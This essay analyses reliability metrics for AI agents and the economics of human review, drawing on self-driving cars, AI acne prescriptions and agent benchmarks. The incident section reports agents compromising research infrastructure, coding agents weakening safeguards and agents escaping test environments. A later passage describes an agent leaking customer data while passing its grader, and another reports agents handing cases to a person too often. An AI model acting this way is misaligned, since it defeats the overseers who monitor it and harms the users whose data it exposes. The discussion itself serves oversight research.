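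None of these incidents would have changed the crash statistics, because nobody was hurt. Even a measure that counted them would hardly have changed, because a service can fail every time in one rare situation and still have a very high average success rate. Suppose one ride in 100,000 meets a freeway closure and the cars handle every closure wrongly. At half a million rides a week, that is five bad rides, and the success rate is still 99.999 percent.

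Such failures also tend to come in groups, so they are less independent than those of separate human drivers. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may well get it right, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

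The suspension also affects later records, because cars that stay off freeways can't enter closed ones. That kind of failure disappears from the data whether or not Waymo has fixed it. The suspension is a sensible precaution that makes the service safer, but anyone comparing figures from before and after it would need to count city and freeway miles separately to avoid mistaking the change in routes for better driving.

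### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Operators can also decide in advance how much of a system's work to check, and check less as the record grows. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's AI system, which has issued new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

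From the 101st patient onwards, nobody checks a prescription before it takes effect, so the system is operating unattended. By the rule of three, 100 patients without an error would establish a success rate of at least about 97 percent, and 500 would establish 99.4 percent. The first stage is therefore too short to establish even 99 percent, but a physician who approves each prescription beforehand can prevent harm as well as measure it. A later review may come too late to protect that patient, though it can still protect the next one.

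Utah also limits the possible damage by letting the system choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Its worst mistakes are therefore likely to be much less serious than those of a system that could prescribe any drug. An error rate of 3 in 100 might be tolerable for skin creams but not for blood thinners. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but in those cases a doctor had originally chosen the drug.

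The weekly sample is mainly a way to notice changes. Suppose a physician checks ten decisions a week and a software update raises the error rate to 5 percent. Each week's sample has a 40 percent chance of including an error, so the physician would typically find one within two or three weeks. If the update raises the rate to only 1 percent, finding the first error would take about ten weeks on average, and a single error would not show that the rate had changed.

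Rare cases are a problem here, as they are for Waymo. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the system always mistakes for acne, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. A reviewing physician who sees only the answers and photographs that the system saw may also make the same mistake and record the case as a success. Following up patients after treatment would catch some of these errors, since an acne cream will not cure a different condition.

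### Incidents without a denominator

The public often learns about serious failures through reports of individual incidents instead of a failure rate. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used for training until it had added restrictions. In October it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A success rate for delegated tasks would not show such failures, because an agent can finish its task and do damage along the way.

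In November, as EconoTimes also reported, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says the company's agents escaped from testing environments. That count doesn't show how reliable the confinement was without the total number of runs. Eighty escapes in a million runs would mean that it held 99.992 percent of the time (four nines), while 80 in 10,000 would mean 99.2 percent (two nines). The count may also be too low. An escape that nobody notices is counted as a successful run, so poor monitoring makes the confinement look more reliable than it is.

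The number of known errors in published work depends on who checks it. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and it made more corrections later in the month, according to The Rundown AI. The sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Someone has to read closely to find such errors, and a busy office may have nobody who reads an agent's routine work that way.

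## Whether high thresholds favour dependable tools or unattended autonomy

An operator who has nobody to review an agent's routine work can give the agent less to do, or wait until it is reliable enough to run unsupervised. High success thresholds could encourage either choice, and people who build and test agents lean towards three views.

Some engineers think that high reliability is easiest to achieve with narrow tasks, short chains of steps and ordinary code. If so, high-threshold measures favour tool-like systems. A developer writing in O'Reilly Radar argues from experience that ordinary code has this advantage. Others think agents must meet high thresholds before they can run unattended, because a person who reviews the work can tolerate far more failures. Rabanser and colleagues argue this, and one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons adds that some tasks need a success rate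 of at least 98 percent to be worth automating. The measures may also favour neither, with the result depending entirely on a test's tasks and its definition of success. Rabanser and colleagues lean towards this view too when they advise judging reliability scores against the needs of a particular use, and *DMAIC-Bench* provides the best evidence for it.

### A card game and the cheapest nines

The developer had a language model play hundreds of hands of blackjack using strategies written in plain English, while ordinary code dealt the cards. The pass rate in the first run appeared to be 57 percent, but a faulty checking step had passed almost every hand, and the true rate was 31 percent. The table shows how later versions raised it.

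| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler data about the deck, and no split hands | 31% | 37% |
| The model has to write out its arithmetic | 37% | 48% |
| A lookup table replaces the language model that checked the play | 48% | 79% |
| A fixed format for the dealer's turn | 79% | 81% |
| An explanation of a rule that looks like bad play | 81% | 84% |
| A different model (Haiku 4.6 instead of Gemini Flash 2.0) | 84% | 94% |

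The biggest gain came from replacing the language model that checked whether the player had followed the strategy with about ten lines of code. That model was wrong 73 percent of the time, and replacing it recovered more than 150 hands that it had wrongly rejected, but the player did not get better at blackjack. Of the 63 points gained in total, 31 came from this replacement, 10 from a different model and 22 from giving the player simpler or more structured work. Part of those 22 came from dropping split hands, in which the model had to keep track of two hands at once. Dropping them raises the pass rate without making the model better at the remaining hands.

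A shorter exercise in the same article is better evidence for using code. A chatbot kept a running score through seven rounds of letter counting, with each answer feeding into the next. The correct total was 60, but two runs ended at 44 and 14. The same chatbot could write a short program that applied the rules correctly every time.

Whether this gives tools an advantage on the measures depends on who chooses the tasks. A company that tests its own product can raise pass^k by refusing difficult requests. A developer can't do that on a public benchmark, where the tasks are fixed. General-purpose models reached 99 percent on τ²-Bench's telephone tasks by getting better at them.

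Time horizons reward narrow tools even less, because the measure depends on success at longer tasks. But the fitted curve can also penalise ambitious agents. METR's researcher points out that an agent's 80% horizon can shorten when it improves on tasks it usually fails, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve and lower the predicted success rate on short ones.

### When checking stops paying

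A simple cost model shows how reliable an agent has to be before its operator should stop reviewing its work. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p and each failure costs L. A review costs c and catches a share d of the failures, in time to prevent the loss. Without review, the expected loss per job is (1 − p)L. With review, the expected cost is c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L, because the operator pays for the check and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper as long as

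p < 1 − c/(dL)

If a review costs $20 and catches 90 percent of failures, and a failure costs $1,000, review saves money until the agent succeeds 97.8 percent of the time. If a failure costs $100,000, review saves money until the agent succeeds 99.98 percent of the time, so the failure rate must be one hundred times lower before skipping review makes financial sense.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule, p < 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review and does not depend on how good the agent is. If 0.5 percent of reviewed work still contains errors, review is never worthwhile above 99.5 percent success, however large the loss from a failure. This version is more realistic when reviewers redo the work themselves, because a tired reviewer can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

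The operator could also have a person do the whole job. Suppose that costs $50, the person makes no mistakes, the agent costs almost nothing to run, and a failure costs $2,500. A review again costs $20 and catches 90 percent of failures, and a person redoes any job that fails review.

| Agent's success rate | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 90% | A person does the job |
| 90% to 99.1% | The agent does the job and a person reviews it |
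| Above 99.1% | The agent works unattended |

If nobody can check the result, the middle arrangement is impossible, and the agent is worth using only above 98 percent. METR's researcher applies the 98 percent figure to this kind of task, where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, which is useful as an assistant but unacceptable alone. That agent falls at the bottom of the middle range. The dollar figures are invented, but they support the view that a tool under review needs only about 90 percent reliability and that the higher nines matter mainly for unattended use.

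The success rate above which review stops paying for itself also depends on the cost of review. If a review takes $100 of a specialist's time and a failure costs $1,000, that rate falls to 88.9 percent, so a company would save money by not reviewing an agent that fails one job in ten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts growing pressure to skip review, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. More capable agents may not reduce that pressure. METR's researcher expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

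A company may also count only its own losses. If a failure costs the company $1,000 and its customers another $99,000, the company has a reason to stop paying for $20 reviews once the agent's success rate reaches 97.8 percent, even though, counting customers' losses, the reviews save more than they cost until the rate reaches 99.98 percent. High thresholds therefore prevent unattended operation only if a regulator, an insurer or the company itself enforces them.

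### Reviewers who skim

The share of failures that reviewers catch is hard to know and depends on their effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. Suppose a $2 skim catches 20 percent of failures that cost $1,000 each. Careful review at $20 is then the cheapest policy up to 97.4 percent success, skimming from there to 99 percent, and no review above that. At 98.5 percent, a company that chooses the cheapest policy will skim, and can truthfully report that a person approves every action even though four in five failures still get through.

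*READY or Not* (2026) compares 496 policies for deciding which cases an agent handles alone and which go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases sent to a person by 23 percentage points. At 80 percent, 311 of the policies met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person, and no policy that let the agent handle any cases reached a target above 77.5 percent. In these tests, the quality of human review limited reliability more than the agent's ability did.

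An agent can also reduce the need for checking by flagging doubtful results. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all the output of a tool that gave no indication of its confidence. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they needed to check only 49 percent, and errors stayed within the permitted rate in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work reduced checking to 44 percent but took 2.3 times as long, and it was the only arrangement to exceed the permitted error rate. Useful confidence scores can therefore halve review work without any change in the success rate, and neither pass^k nor the 80% horizon would show the improvement. Firms would have to test this on their own work, since leading agents' stated confidence poorly predicted their success on GAIA.

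Reviewing only some of the work can be cheaper than reviewing everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews. If h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, c is the cost of a review and β measures how strongly errors spread, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

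provided the result lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and h at 30 percent of c, the operator should leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed and check the rest. If errors don't spread, the best policy is all or nothing, as in the simpler model. Utah's acne pilot ends with partial review of this kind, in the form of a weekly sample.

### When stopping is the right answer

If high-threshold measures are neutral, changing the tasks or the definition of success should change which behaviour they reward. *DMAIC-Bench* can test this because its agents sometimes have to stop. It is named after a five-stage method for improving industrial processes (define, measure, analyse, improve and control), in which later stages depend on earlier ones. For example, statistics about rejected circuit boards mean little if the inspectors can't agree on which boards to reject.

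The benchmark has 97 tasks based on 15 industrial cases. In 48 tasks the evidence supports continuing the usual analyses, in 18 the agent should switch to a different analysis, and in 31 it should stop early. The agent has to work out from the data which applies. At 40 decision points, the benchmark includes versions with data that support opposite decisions, so an agent can't do well by always stopping. An agent solves a task only if it gets every graded decision right.

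Thirteen agents attempted every task three times. On first attempts at the paired decision points, they were right 92 percent of the time when they should have continued, but only 19 percent when they should have stopped or diverted. Across all tasks, the agents solved 23 to 37 percent at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 10 to 29 percent all three times (pass^3).

| Correct course | GPT-6 Astra, at least once in three | GPT-6 Astra, all three times | GLM-5.3-Flash, at least once in three | GLM-5.3-Flash, all three times |
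|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue (48 tasks) | 20 | 17 | 26 | 15 |
| Divert (18 tasks) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop (31 tasks) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| All 97 tasks | 33% | 29% | 37% | 20% |

GLM-5.3-Flash leads on pass@3 and Astra leads on pass^3. Astra solved 10 of the 31 stopping tasks all three times and failed the other 21 all three times. Its outcome consistency on these tasks would be a perfect 1 by Princeton's formula, even though it failed about two-thirds of them.

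One of the stopping tasks concerns the circuit boards. The inspectors' agreement is still below the required level after the factory rewrites its criteria, so the project should end there. All 13 agents calculated the agreement correctly on their first attempt, but they all went on to analyse the rejection figures instead of stopping.

The researchers then told two agents that stopping at a failed requirement counts as a complete answer, and tested them on 32 tasks, again with three attempts each. Astra's accuracy rose from 21 to 70 percent on decisions to stop or divert, but fell from 81 to 70 percent on decisions to continue. The share of tasks on which its attempts disagreed rose from 4 to 12 percent. Astra became less consistent but much better at telling the two situations apart, so an operator who chose between the instructions by consistency alone would have picked the worse one. The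 same permission did not help DeepSeek-v4-pro. An explicit rule against running an analysis whose requirements had failed raised its accuracy on stopping or diverting from 19 to 44 percent, but also made its attempts disagree more often.

The results also depended on how errors were defined. The grading program marks an agent wrong for running a forbidden analysis, even if its report warns readers not to rely on the result. Human experts reviewed 60 decisions and judged whether the reports drew invalid conclusions. On this sample, the gap between accuracy at continuing and accuracy at stopping or diverting was 73 points by the program's standard and 25 points by the experts'. The program is also stricter than normal practice. In a private collection of real projects, only 16 of 63 studies of measuring equipment applied one criterion that the benchmark enforces.

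These results are good evidence for the neutral view. Stopping earns credit under pass^3 here only because the benchmark includes tasks where stopping is correct. Without such tasks, an agent that always continued would not be penalised.

### How τ-bench scores a handover

A customer-service agent that is unsure acts most like a tool when it hands the case to a person. τ-bench includes a transfer function for this, which the company policies allow only when the request is beyond what the agent can do. The grading program described by Yao and colleagues checks only the final database and any required facts, so it gives no credit for the transfer. A handover passes only if no further change to the database was due and the customer already had the required facts. An agent that is unsure about a legitimate refund and transfers the customer therefore fails, as does an agent that refunds the wrong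 amount.

Suppose an agent always gets 80 cases in 100 right and has an even chance on the other 20, which all require a change to the database. If it attempts everything, its pass^1 is 90 percent. If it hands over the 20 uncertain cases, its pass^1 is 80 percent. But if each mistake costs the company $1,000 and each handover costs $50, attempting everything costs $10,000 and handing over costs $1,000. Under pass^8, both policies score about 80 percent, so guessing gains almost nothing, but handing over still earns no credit.

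Agents can also ask for help too often. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) found that agents transferred customers too often, especially when the customers were impatient or wanted an unavailable service. It therefore removed the transfer tool from its tests, along with the eight τ-bench scenarios where a transfer is the right answer. This makes agents easier to compare, but the scores apply only to agents that cannot transfer customers.

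Many tasks in τ²-Bench require the agent to refuse a request. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies these as the tasks where grading by outcome and grading by behaviour give different results, because the database looks the same whether the agent refused for a good reason or did nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that ends every conversation immediately. This agent scored 38 percent on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 percent on the shop tasks, for pass^k at any k. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, averaged 35 percent on the airline tasks, and its pass^k fell as k rose, so the agent that did nothing outscored it on those tasks at every k.

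### Minimum results for financial agents

A company that sets its own standards can give agents credit for stopping and asking. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a common format for doing this in financial firms. The September 2026 working draft comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, and several other institutions. A profile states that an agent works reliably with a given degree of autonomy, in a given setting, for given types of action and under given controls. The draft defines five tiers of autonomy.

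| Tier | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | Drafts one email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every important action | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each change to the records |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain | Closes low-risk trading alerts and passes on the rest |
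| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | Accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds |

Testers set minimum results, called floors, before they run the agent. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance. The draft keeps the results separate instead of combining them into one score. It also calls for tests of whether the agent recognises the limits of its role and passes cases on when it should. Changing the model, adding tools or removing controls can make the profile invalid.

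The draft also includes a check on whether people actually review the proposals they approve. If the logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, an agent nominally at T2 counts as T3. Testers can insert incorrect proposals, see how many the reviewers catch, and block the rest before they do harm. This would measure the cost model's d, which most operators have to guess.

More autonomy doesn't always mean more risk in this scheme. A fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less dangerous, judged by its possible actions alone, than one that prepares a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Hsu and colleagues add that a T4 agent with a well-tested way of shutting down safely may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person. This complicates the rule that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because a sensible minimum would also depend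 on what the agent can do and whether anyone can undo its actions.

The proposal could serve dependable tools and unattended agents equally well, since both can have a profile and each must meet the floors for its own role. It is still a draft out for comment, and it does not yet provide evidence that agents with a profile fail less often or less seriously in use than agents without one.

### Severe failures and consistent mistakes

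A success rate counts every failure equally, whatever it costs. Suppose one agent fails once in 100 jobs at a cost of $100, and another fails once in 10,000 jobs at a cost of $1 million. The second agent has the higher success rate, 99.99 percent compared with 99 percent, but its expected loss is $100 per job compared with $1. A $20 review of each job that catches 90 percent of failures is therefore worth paying for only with the second agent, though an operator who looked only at success rates would choose to review the first.

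Repeated success can also hide behaviour that the grader doesn't check. On every run, an agent might issue the correct refund and also copy the customer's details to an outside service. The agent's pass^k would be 100 percent at any k if the grader checked only the refund. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. They add that optimising for the scores without fixing the underlying faults could create a false sense of security, and that companies could use a high score to justify deploying an agent too early.

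In some work, consistency isn't desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. Its users would prefer more variety and can discard bad suggestions.

### Have the measures changed how developers build agents?

Sierra, the company that introduced pass^k, makes the most direct claim that the metric influenced how a model was developed. It says Anthropic's team learned from pass^k that even strong models became less successful over repeated attempts, and responded by adding self-reflection and longer reasoning before acting. Sierra also reports that Anthropic's model cards discuss pass^k, and that researchers are exploring reinforcement learning to improve consistency. But Sierra benefits if its benchmark is seen as influential, and it quotes nobody at Anthropic. Longer reasoning also raises average success, so Anthropic had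 good reasons to adopt it even without pass^k.

Outcome consistency improved little in Princeton's tests, which suggests that developers had not widely trained for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers did train for calibration and safety, which both improved noticeably.

The blackjack project is better documented, though much smaller. The developer ran hundreds of hands with each version, measuring an ordinary pass rate rather than pass^k. The failures led to changes including moving work into ordinary code and switching to a different model.
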